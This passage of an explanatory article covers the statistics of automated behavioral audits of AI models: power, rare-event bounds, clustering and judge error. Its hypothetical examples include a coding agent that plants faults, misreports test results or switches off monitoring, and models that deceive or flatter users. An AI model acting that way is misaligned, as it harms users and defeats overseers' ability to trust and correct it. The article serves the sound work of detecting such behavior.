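# Effect size, statistical power and rare behaviors in automated audits of AI models

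## Two ways an automated audit can mislead

Researchers who test a language model often want to know how it behaves as well as what it can do. For example, they may ask whether it flatters its users, conceals its mistakes, or works against the people who supervise it. People can't settle all these questions by reading answers themselves, so other language models now do much of the work. An automated audit is a test of a model's behavior in which other language models write the prompts, propose the claims or score the answers. The model being audited is the target model, and the judge is the model or rule that decides whether a response shows the behavior. Such audits already inform decisions about real systems. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it has used its audit tool Petri in the alignment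 assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An automated audit draws its findings from samples of the target model's answers, which can mislead in two opposite ways. A very large sample can reveal a statistically significant difference between two models that is too small to matter. A small sample can miss a serious behavior that the target model shows only occasionally, such as deception or sabotage.

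### One audit, step by step

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built an audit for the common situation in which a developer has altered a model, perhaps by further training, and wants to know what else changed. The original and altered models answer the same bank of prompts under the same settings. One bank covers 135 traits, such as agreeableness, with 1,000 statements for each, and every prompt asks the model whether it would say a given statement.

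The researchers then split the prompts for each trait into two parts. A strong language model read about 20 answers each from the original and altered models, all to prompts from one part, and wrote a short, plain claim about how the two differed. In one case, the altered model was a small Llama model retrained on another system's written-out reasoning. According to a typical claim, the original drifted into asides and occasionally endorsed problematic statements, while the retrained version reasoned step by step and stressed its limits as an AI.

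Pope and colleagues test the claims on fresh data from the other part of the prompts. A cheaper model acts as judge. It sees the claim and one answer at a time, without knowing which model wrote the answer, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the claim's description of the original model. If the claim is accurate, answers from the original should score higher. The researchers measure the separation as an AUC, the probability that a random answer from one model outscores a random answer from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They then use a statistical test to check whether the separation is larger than chance would readily produce, and discard the claims that fail. For the retrained Llama model, 108 of the 135 claims passed on average. On the same prompts, no claims passed for a different model, which had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books.

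Not every audit ends with a test of this kind. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool, also called Petri, for which a researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario. An auditor model acts out the scenario with the target over several turns, and a judge scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user. Researchers then sort the transcripts by score and read the ones that look most interesting. The first published run used 111 seed instructions and five auditor models, which produced 555 transcripts for each of 14 target models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and Anthropic has since connected Petri to Bloom, a companion tool for studying a chosen behavior in depth.

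### Patterns and striking examples

A transcript in which a model lies to its user shows that the model can do this, and it may be reason enough to investigate. But it gives very little information about how often the model lies.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, define a pattern of behavior as a predictive relationship between inputs and outputs, which a collection of noteworthy instances does not establish. Such a pattern can be tested, for instance that a model asked to summarize a famous novel writes more than 100 words over 20% of the time. That is a claim about a rate, the share of responses or conversations under a stated set of prompts that show the behavior.

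A behavior's measured rate depends on the set of prompts used. Take a hypothetical target that deceives its user in 10% of runs of one Petri scenario and never in the other 110. Its rate is 10% in that scenario but about 0.09% over the whole set of 555 transcripts. If the scenario is run five times, there is a 59% chance that no run shows the deception. Anthropic says Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many seed instructions aren't designed to elicit the behavior that a given score measures, but it regards comparisons between models as generally informative.

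### Half a percentage point in 50,000 responses

Comparing two models, though, raises the question of how large the difference between them is. Suppose auditors collect 50,000 responses from each model, and the judge labels 10.0% of model A's responses and 10.5% of model B's as opening with a compliment to the user.

The effect size is how large the difference is, here half a percentage point, or a ratio of 1.05. To see whether chance could account for it, the auditors need its standard error, the typical size of the random fluctuation in the gap. With the formulas that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for comparing two models, the calculation is:

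z = (0.105 − 0.100) / √(0.100 × 0.900 / 50,000 + 0.105 × 0.895 / 50,000) ≈ 2.6

The gap is about 2.6 standard errors wide, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.009. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the models had the same true rate and every other assumption in the calculation held. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so this result is well within the threshold. This does not mean there is a 0.9% chance that the models have the same true rate, because the calculation assumes equal rates from the start. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts that misreading first in its list of 25 misinterpretations.

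A 95% confidence interval gives a range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers computed such intervals over many valid studies, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Here the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 points. This is much more useful than the p-value because it shows that even the largest plausible gap is under one point.

The p-value alone would not have shown this. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which gives the American Statistical Association's position, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) state that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that people commonly mistake significance for evidence of a large or meaningful effect, and that misunderstandings of this sort occur even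 among people with advanced statistical training.

Keeping the observed rates at 10.0% and 10.5% and changing only the number of responses makes the dependence on sample size plain:

| Responses per model | z | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the gap, in points | Power if the true gap is half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.26 | 0.79 | −3.3 to +4.3 | 6% |
| 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.41 | −0.7 to +1.7 | 13% |
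| 50,000 | 2.6 | 0.009 | +0.1 to +0.9 | 74% |

The last column shows statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that a given sample detects with a stated power, usually 80%. With a starting rate of 10%, it is a little over half a percentage point for 50,000 responses per model and about 10 points for 200. With 200 responses, the rate would therefore have to roughly double for the test to detect the difference reliably. Miller suggests calculating the minimum detectable effect in advance to decide whether an evaluation is worth running.

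Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. With 500 responses per model, an observed gap must be nearly 4 points to be significant. If the true gap is half a point, every significant result overstates it more than sevenfold. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) describes this exaggeration as a general risk of small samples in language research.

The half-point gap might not even be real. The formula above treats the 50,000 responses as independent, but they often are not, for example when many prompts are paraphrases of one question. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading-comprehension test about three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60%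 too small. If the standard error in the illustration were 40% too small, the correct z would be about 1.6 and the result would no longer be significant. Many published comparisons print scores with no error bars. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, re-analyzed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

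### Once in a thousand conversations

An audit can also make the opposite mistake and miss a rare behavior. Suppose a target model sabotages its user's work in one conversation out of 1,000, and an audit consists of 200 independent conversations. Each conversation has a 0.999 chance of containing no sabotage, so the chance that all 200 contain none is 0.999 to the power 200, or about 0.82.

So even with a judge that never makes an error, the audit has an 82% chance of finding no sabotage, which means its power against this behavior is 18%. A report of "no sabotage in 200 conversations" would be accurate, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the model does not commit sabotage. Greenland and colleagues warn against the same inference in ordinary significance testing, where people take a non-significant result as proof that an effect is absent or small. They point out that noise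 can hide even large effects in a small study.

A model that commits sabotage in one of every 1,000 conversations does so rarely, in the usual sense of well below one in a hundred. Over a million similar conversations, it would still commit about 1,000 acts of sabotage. Standard sample-size formulas give the number of conversations an audit would need for a good chance of seeing one.

### Why automation makes both mistakes easier

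Human testers rarely collect 50,000 answers, but that number is ordinary for an automated audit. Pope and colleagues generated between 16,000 and 82,000 texts for each combination of altered model and prompt bank. Proposing and testing a claim cost them about $0.09 on average, or roughly $12 for 135 claims. At such prices, an auditor can easily keep adding data until a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Greenland and colleagues note that in a large study, small violations of the assumptions can have the same effect as small real differences. For example, a judge that is slightly more likely to flag flattery in longer answers could produce the half-point gap by itself if one model writes longer answers.

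The results for the Harry Potter model are a mild example of a small difference reaching statistical significance. On a bank of sentence-completion prompts, about ten claims per run passed the test, with an average AUC of 0.59. Pope and colleagues call the impact mild. They used 400 judgments per claim for this model. Under their planning formula, a test with 80 judgments needs an AUC of about 0.61 to reach significance, even without any correction for the number of claims. A typical one of these claims would therefore have failed with 80 judgments, even though the difference between the models would have been the same.

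Auditors can easily generate many samples but still miss rare behavior, because they tend to spread the samples over many claims. An audit of 20,000 conversations would almost certainly catch a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 if every conversation tested for it. If the conversations were divided evenly among 100 claims, each claim would get 200, and the chance of missing the behavior would again be 82%. Pope and colleagues worked with similar numbers. They used 80 to 400 judgments per claim, half of them on answers from the altered model. A behavior that occurs once in 1,000 answers would be absent 96% of the time from 40 such answers and 82% of the time from 200. Pope and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the method examines typical outputs and may miss rare failures.

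Testing many claims also means that each one needs stronger evidence. If an auditor tested 135 false claims at the 0.05 level, about seven would pass by chance. Auditors therefore try to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Madras and colleagues measured false discovery rates of roughly 0.4 to 0.95 for several audit methods that use no statistical test and instead have a language model decide from its own reading which patterns are real.

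However, stricter standards reduce statistical power. Pope and colleagues calculate that detecting an AUC of 0.65 with 80% power takes 92 judgments for a single claim, and 264 at the strictest threshold that a correction for 135 claims might impose. Madras and colleagues reserved half of each audit's budget for fresh tests, divided that half equally among the proposed claims, and applied a procedure that controls false discoveries. The false discovery rate fell to about their target, but the number of true discoveries also fell, by 36% on average.

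### When half a point matters

Whether a difference of half a percentage point matters depends on the behavior. In a million conversations, it amounts to 5,000 cases. If a model already opens 100,000 of those conversations with a compliment, 5,000 more would hardly change anyone's decision about which model to use. But few developers would knowingly release a model whose rate of planting faults in users' code had risen from zero to 0.5%, which is 5,000 acts of sabotage per million conversations. An audit of 200 conversations would miss sabotage at that rate 37% of the time.

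A p-value doesn't contain this information, which has to come from a judgment about consequences. Auditors can express that judgment as a smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference or rate that would change a decision. They set it before anyone looks at the data. It might be several percentage points for compliments but could be far below one in 1,000 for sabotage, and a sample of a few hundred conversations has almost no power to detect a rate that low.

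## How many samples a rare behavior needs

Auditors need far fewer responses to see a rare behavior once than to show that its rate has doubled. Both numbers grow if the judge makes mistakes or the prompts resemble one another.

### Seeing a behavior at least once

Let p be the rate of the behavior and n the number of independent responses. As in the earlier example of 200 conversations, the chance that none of them shows the behavior is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

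chance of at least one sighting = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^n can be no larger than 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At a rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so auditors need 299 responses.

| True rate | Responses for an 80% chance of a sighting | Responses for a 95% chance | Chance that 2,100 responses show nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
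| 1% | 161 | 299 | under 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 12% |
| 0.01% | 16,094 | 29,956 | 81% |

For rare behaviors the 95% column is close to 3/p, so a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares eight public safety test sets, and the last column uses the size of the largest. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% rate, but none has the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% rate. Ordinary sampling requires this many responses, but importance sampling can require fewer because it makes rare outputs artificially common and then corrects for having done so.

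### What zero sightings establish

Consider an audit of 200 conversations that turns up no sabotage. A model with a true rate of 1% would produce this clean record 13% of the time, so the auditors can't reasonably exclude 1%. A model with a rate of 3% would produce it only 0.2% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

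If a behavior never appears in 200 conversations, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is 1.49%. Because ln(0.05) is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing it in 1983. In 1995, Eypasch and colleagues argued for reporting such bounds for medical complications that have not yet occurred, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

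The audit therefore supports the claim that the rate is below 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Claiming a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take 2,995 conversations in which the behavior never appeared. No number of such conversations could show that the model never does this, because a low enough rate could always produce the same result.

The same reasoning works for any number of sightings and leads to the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact interval for a rate. The one-sided 95% upper bound rises to about 4.7/n after one sighting and about 6.3/n after two. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side, so its upper end after zero sightings is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. Auditors should state whether their bound is one-sided or two-sided.

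The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when the observed rate is zero, because it gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/n) = 0 and an interval from 0% to 0%. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, has the same problem because a resample of zeros contains only zeros. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) finds that both kinds of interval perform poorly on small evaluations and recommends better-suited frequentist or Bayesian intervals.

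Auditors who plan on a clean record also need to know how often an acceptable model would produce one. A model with a true rate of 0.05% would show the behavior at least once in 78% of audits of 2,995 conversations, so most audits of this size would fail to confirm that its rate is below 0.1%. To have an 80% chance of a clean record, the model would need a rate of about one in 13,400.

Kaur asks instead how far a clean record should shift someone's belief between two particular rates. A clean record of 520 responses is 0.77 times as likely if the rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, so it barely changes the odds. Halving the odds of the higher rate takes 1,386 clean responses, and dividing them by ten takes 4,602. If the two rates seemed equally likely at the start, and releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's decision rule requires 9,204 clean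 responses.

Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the practical limit. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean trials wouldn't halve the odds that the model is unsafe, and Kaur concludes that developers should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger test sets. However, the argument depends on how well the test separates safe models from unsafe ones. If a red-teaming campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed campaign would cut the odds by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison above. Those percentages are illustrative, and auditors would have to measure the success rate against unsafe models on a model known to have the behavior.

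A bound on single attempts also doesn't translate directly into a bound on long tasks. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten trials of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than in the audit, which the audit does not test.

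### Telling two rates apart

Comparing two models takes many more responses, because chance affects both measured rates. With n responses from each model, the standard error of the gap is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n. For significance at the 5% level, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors. To clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

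n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, this is:

n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500 responses per model

| Rates to tell apart | Responses per model | Expected sightings in the two models | Responses per model after correction for 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10.5% | 57,800 | 5,780 and 6,060 | 137,500 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,670 | 23 and 47 | 11,100 |
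| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 | 56,000 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 235,000 | 24 and 47 | 560,000 |

In each of the three lower rows, one model shows the behavior twice as often as the other, and the auditors need about 23 sightings from one model and 47 from the other. For rare behaviors, the number of sightings limits what auditors can learn, and collecting more responses helps mainly by producing more sightings. Pairing the models' answers to the same prompts can reduce the sample needed if the models tend to show the behavior on the same prompts.

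A sample large enough to bound one rate may be too small to compare two. A run with no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, puts a model's failure rate below 0.57%. But by Kaur's calculation, a comparison on the same prompts has only 23% power to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%. To report that two models are equally safe, auditors would need an equivalence test, which tests whether the difference is smaller than a stated margin.

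### The cost of testing many claims

The last column of the table uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of claims. With 100 claims, each must be significant at the 0.05% level instead of 5%, so the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.48. The first factor grows from 7.85 to (3.48 + 0.84)² ≈ 18.7, which makes the required sample about 2.4 times as large.

This factor rises slowly, from about 1.7 for ten claims to 3.1 for 1,000. Giving every claim its own prompts increases the number of responses far more, since 100 claims at 56,000 responses each require 5.6 million responses per model. If every claim can be tested on the same responses, 56,000 per model are enough, although the judge still has to make 5.6 million judgments on each model.

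Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding, which is stricter than many audits need. The library *evalci* also offers Holm's procedure, which gives the same guarantee but relaxes the threshold as claims pass, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate. If 20 of the 100 claims pass under Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%, the effective threshold is 1%, and the sample grows by a factor of only about 1.5. But auditors don't know in advance how many claims will pass.

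Clean records need a correction too. If auditors want 95% confidence that all 100 upper bounds hold at once, each bound rises from the rule of three's 3/n to about 7.6/n.

### When there are only a few sightings

The two-rate formula assumes that the observed gap follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when sightings are few. For example, if 200 responses from each of two models contain no sightings for the first model and four for the second, the normal calculation gives z = 2.02 and a p-value of 0.04, which looks significant. But if the models were equally prone to the behavior, each sighting would be about equally likely to come from either. All four would then come from the same model about one time in eight, as often as four coin tosses all land the same way. Fisher's exact test calculates this probability exactly and gives a p-value of 0.12. At this sample size,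 if the first model had no sightings, the second would need six for the difference to be significant.

Fisher's test is safer for small counts, but planning for it raises the required sample in the example from 23,500 responses to about 25,500. Simulation is more flexible. Auditors assume a pair of true rates, generate thousands of simulated audits with the intended prompts and judge, and run the intended test on each. The share of significant results is the power. They then increase the sample until the power reaches 80%.

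Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) found in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* that an audit's power can depend heavily on whether its sample size comes from a formula or a simulation. They studied audits for contamination, meaning that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Sample sizes from a textbook formula based on the normal distribution should have given 80% power, but the real power was between 1% and 74% in all nine settings that passed their validity checks. The formula typically gave only about 60% of the items needed. Simulating the actual test gave sample sizes with 79% to 92% power in eight settings. In the ninth, simulated power never reached 80%, so the simulation gave no sample size, whereas the formula had given 22 items, with a power of 1%.

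Shihab and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the failure, which may lie partly in the conservative test they used. Their samples were small, so the result doesn't show that the formula would be as far off with 23,500 responses. Auditors who expect to see a behavior only a few times still have good reason to simulate their plan.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

All the sample sizes so far assume independent responses. An audit that collects 20 responses to each of 100 scenarios has 2,000 responses, but they aren't independent, because a scenario that elicits the behavior once will probably elicit it again.

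Let ρ be the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts, known as the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if every prompt has the same rate, and 1 if each prompt always produces the behavior or never does. Write σ² for the variance of a single response. Averaging m answers to one prompt reduces only the part of the variance that comes from within the prompt, so the average for a prompt has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. Averaging over k prompts divides this by k, which gives:

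variance of the measured rate = σ²/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for km independent responses. The second, the design effect, is the factor by which dependence between responses increases that variance. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 2,000 responses give about as much precision as 300 independent ones (2,000/6.7).

Losses of this size occur in real audits. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, used 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses. Its published confidence intervals were 2.3 times too narrow, but every main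 effect kept the same direction when the researchers allowed for the clustering.

When a behavior is rare, dependence between samples also raises the chance of missing it entirely. If 1% of scenarios can trigger the behavior, and those do so in 10% of runs, the overall rate is 0.1%. Auditors who run 3,000 different scenarios once each then have a 5% chance of missing the behavior. If they run 150 scenarios 20 times each, the chance is 27%, because few or none of the 150 may be able to trigger it.

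Here ρ is about 0.1, and the design effect reduces the 3,000 responses to about 1,040. Putting 1,040 into the formula for independent responses would give a 35% chance of a miss instead of 27%. The design effect describes variance and is only a rough guide to the probability of seeing no cases. Kaur therefore advises against using the reduced sample size in a Clopper–Pearson interval and recommends modeling the dependence directly, for example with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each prompt has its own rate. A simpler option is to count scenarios instead of responses. If none of the 150 scenarios shows the behavior in any of its 20 runs, the exact upper bound on the share of scenarios that would show it at least once in 20 runs is 2.0%. The overall rate can't be higher than that share, so 2.0% is also an upper bound on the overall rate, though a loose one.

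Auditors also have to count sightings of a behavior in the same unit as the model's responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which described four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The developers had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can work out the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, but not how often a user would see one.

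### More prompts or more answers per prompt

If new prompts take no extra effort to produce, auditors should use one answer per prompt, because the design effect for a fixed number of responses is smallest when m is 1. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit of k/ρ. With 100 prompts and ρ = 0.3, that limit is 333, and 20 answers per prompt already give an effective sample of about 300. In Miller's example, where ρ is one-third, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

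Repetition makes sense when prompts are expensive. If writing and checking a prompt costs as much as C answers, the total cost is proportional to k(C + m). Minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives:

best m = √[C × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

For C = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the best m is about 5 answers per scenario. The audit with 100 scenarios and 20 answers each would cost as much as 3,000 answers. The same money would pay for 200 scenarios with 5 answers each, equivalent to about 455 independent answers instead of 300.

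When a language model writes the prompts, C is small, and the formula favors new prompts. But automatically written prompts may be variations on a few themes, and then the themes are the real clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of such clustering on a mathematics benchmark whose problems come from templates. The standard deviation of the score across samples was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates.

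Qiu also tested whether a small pilot could predict this loss. The textbook design effect predicted an increase of 2.8 times, but the increase on the held-out problems was 3.5 times. A calculation that accounted for the limited pool of templates was nearly exact on average, although individual pilots erred by up to about 16%. The loss was small on a programming benchmark, where tasks from the same code repository had far less in common. The success rates in these tests were far above 1%, so it is unclear how well a pilot would predict the loss for a rare behavior.

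Repeated answers to the same prompt are more useful when auditors care about the particular prompts they have. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from a small Llama model matched the majority verdict of 20 answers to the same prompt 92.5% of the time, and three answers raised this to 95%. *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions. Claims about a model's behavior in general are about the wider population. Generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because it includes the uncertainty from selecting the questions, so a difference between two models can be significant for the benchmark but not for the wider population.

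NIST recommends that evaluators state which of the two they are measuring. The report also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate separately how much results vary between questions and between repeated answers to the same question. Auditors can use these estimates to obtain ρ. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) also derives the number of repetitions from a pilot. Żatuchin had withdrawn an earlier set of fixed recommendations that turned out to rest on synthetic data. Żatuchin also says that NIST AI 800-3 recommends power analysis by simulation, although NIST's announcement doesn't mention such a recommendation.

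### When the judge makes mistakes

When a behavior is rare, most of the cases that even a good judge flags can be false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of responses show the behavior, and the judge flags 90% of those (its sensitivity) and 1% of the rest (its false-alarm rate). Of 100,000 responses, 100 show the behavior, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct, and the share of responses flagged, about 1.1%, is almost 11 times the true rate.

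In principle, auditors can correct for this. If s is the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the true rate is:

(share flagged − f) / (s − f) = (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.1%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. When a behavior is rare, the correction is accurate only if the false-alarm rate, f, is known very precisely. If f were 1.1% and the auditors assumed 1%, they would estimate the behavior's rate at 0.21%, more than double its true rate. Measuring f to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 responses known to be free of the behavior.

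False alarms also make differences between models harder to detect. With this judge, true rates of 0.1% and 0.2% become flagged rates of 1.09% and 1.18%. By the two-rate formula, telling the flagged rates apart takes about 222,000 responses per model, compared with 23,500 for the true rates.

The practical remedy is to check the flagged responses again. People could read all 1,089, about 1% of the total. If they made no errors, they would confirm the 90 real cases and discard the rest. A second judge model with the same error rates, whose errors were independent of the first one's, would keep 81 real cases and about ten false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. If it instead repeated half of the first judge's false alarms, that share would fall to about 14%.

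Judges tend to share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judge models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent judges. Repeated ratings from the same model add even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one judge were worth between one and two independent ratings.

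A second check can't recover the ten real cases that the first judge missed, because it covers only flagged responses. Checking some of the unflagged responses helps very little. Only ten of the 98,911 are real cases, so a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Auditors can instead measure sensitivity by giving the judge known examples of the behavior, though planted examples may be easier to recognize than natural ones. They can also have the first judge flag responses more readily, which catches more real cases but sends more false alarms to the second check.

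Missed cases increase the required sample. If a behavior occurs in 0.1% of responses, an audit with 90% sensitivity and a perfect second check confirms it in only 0.09%. A 95% chance of confirming at least one case then requires 3,328 responses instead of 2,995.

### Planning an audit

Suppose a developer wants to release a coding agent but worries that it might plant faults in code, misreport test results or switch off monitoring.

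1. Define the trial and the prompts. Here a trial is one complete coding session, on tasks that represent the agent's intended use. A series of messages in which an auditor model adapts to earlier replies counts as one trial, however long it is.

2. Choose the smallest rate of interest before collecting data. The developer decides that a rate of 0.1% for any of the three behaviors would stop the release, and wants 95% confidence. For one behavior, independent sessions and a perfect judge, 2,995 clean sessions would be enough.

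3. Allow for the number of claims. With three behaviors, each bound may fail with a probability of only 1.67%. This raises the number to 4,093.

4. Measure the judge. It catches 90 of 100 planted cases of each behavior, so its sensitivity is probably between 82% and 95%. The developer plans with 82%, which raises the number to about 5,000. People will read every flagged session.

5. Allow for dependence. The tasks come in families of five similar ones. A pilot without any sightings can't reveal ρ, so the developer borrows a value of 0.1 from a milder and more common behavior. The design effect is 1.4, which gives 7,000 sessions in 1,400 families. A beta-binomial calculation gives about 6,000, so this leaves some margin. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would call for 11,000 sessions, and it might be cheaper to write more varied tasks.

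6. Check whether a good model would pass. If the agent's true rate for a behavior is 0.01%, it has only about a 53% chance of getting through 7,000 sessions without a confirmed sighting. The developer therefore decides in advance to allow one sighting per behavior. Keeping the same confidence then takes about 10,300 sessions, and the chance of passing on each behavior rises to about 76%.

7. Simulate the whole plan, including the families of tasks, the judge's errors and the rule for passing, with several values of ρ. At a false-alarm rate of 1% for each behavior, people should expect to read about 310 flags.

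8. Report the numbers that a reader would need to recalculate the bound. These include the confirmed sightings and the sessions, the number of task families, the assumed ρ and the judge's results on the planted cases. Developers rarely publish this much. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, and no information about how far the responses depended on one another.

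## Deciding which differences are large enough to matter

The coding agent's developer decided that a rate of 0.1% would stop the release. That choice largely determined the size of the audit, and it could not have been derived from a statistical formula. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises researchers to justify the smallest effect of interest on practical, clinical or economic grounds. Auditors can follow a convention, fix a margin in percentage points, use a ratio of rates, or derive a limit from the harm a behavior would cause. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two models.

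### Conventions and fixed margins

The best-known convention comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called a difference between two averages small at 0.2 standard deviations, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8. For two rates, Cohen used the same cut-offs on a different scale:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₂) − 2 arcsin(√p₁)

A rise from 0% to 1% gives h = 0.2, which barely reaches the threshold for a small effect. If the behavior were sabotage and the model handled ten million conversations a day, that rise would mean 100,000 acts of sabotage a day.

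The cut-offs also mean something different when researchers apply them to another measure. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of copyright infringement, applies 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to Cliff's delta. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random value from one group exceeds a random value from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. For bell-shaped scores with equal spread, a difference at Cohen's cut-off for "large" has a Cliff's delta of about 0.43, which is small by the paper's cut-offs.

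A margin in percentage points is easier to interpret, but it still needs a reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treats gaps of less than five points within a group of eight models as negligible, because the gap between that group and another is 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allows three points on a 100-point quality scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. Both margins are small compared with other variation in the same study, which may be reason enough when choosing between models on quality, but not when testing for a behavior such as sabotage. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) has a weaker justification for its ten-point margin, and acknowledges that its records contain no rationale based on deployment costs or power.

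The equivalence margin can decide the result, so it matters whether researchers choose it before or after seeing the results. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model designs by their prediction loss. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten did with 0.03. For *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal activations, a reviewer proposed a seven-point margin after the researchers had seen the main results. All five comparisons fell within it, but the paper labels the analysis exploratory because nobody had shown independently that seven points was negligible.

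Researchers who have no defensible margin can report the tightest margin their data support and let readers apply their own. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would differ significantly from chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does the same but calls its results "exclusion bounds" rather than findings of equivalence. One of its replications could exclude only effects of 0.427 standard deviations or more, and the paper calls that result inconclusive.

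### Points, ratios and events

Suppose that after an update, the rate of a severe behavior rises from 0.01% to 0.03%, and the model handles ten million conversations a day. The thresholds in this table are illustrative:

| Method | Threshold | Size of the change | Does it matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's convention | h = 0.2 | h = 0.015 | No |
| Fixed margin | 2 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points | No |
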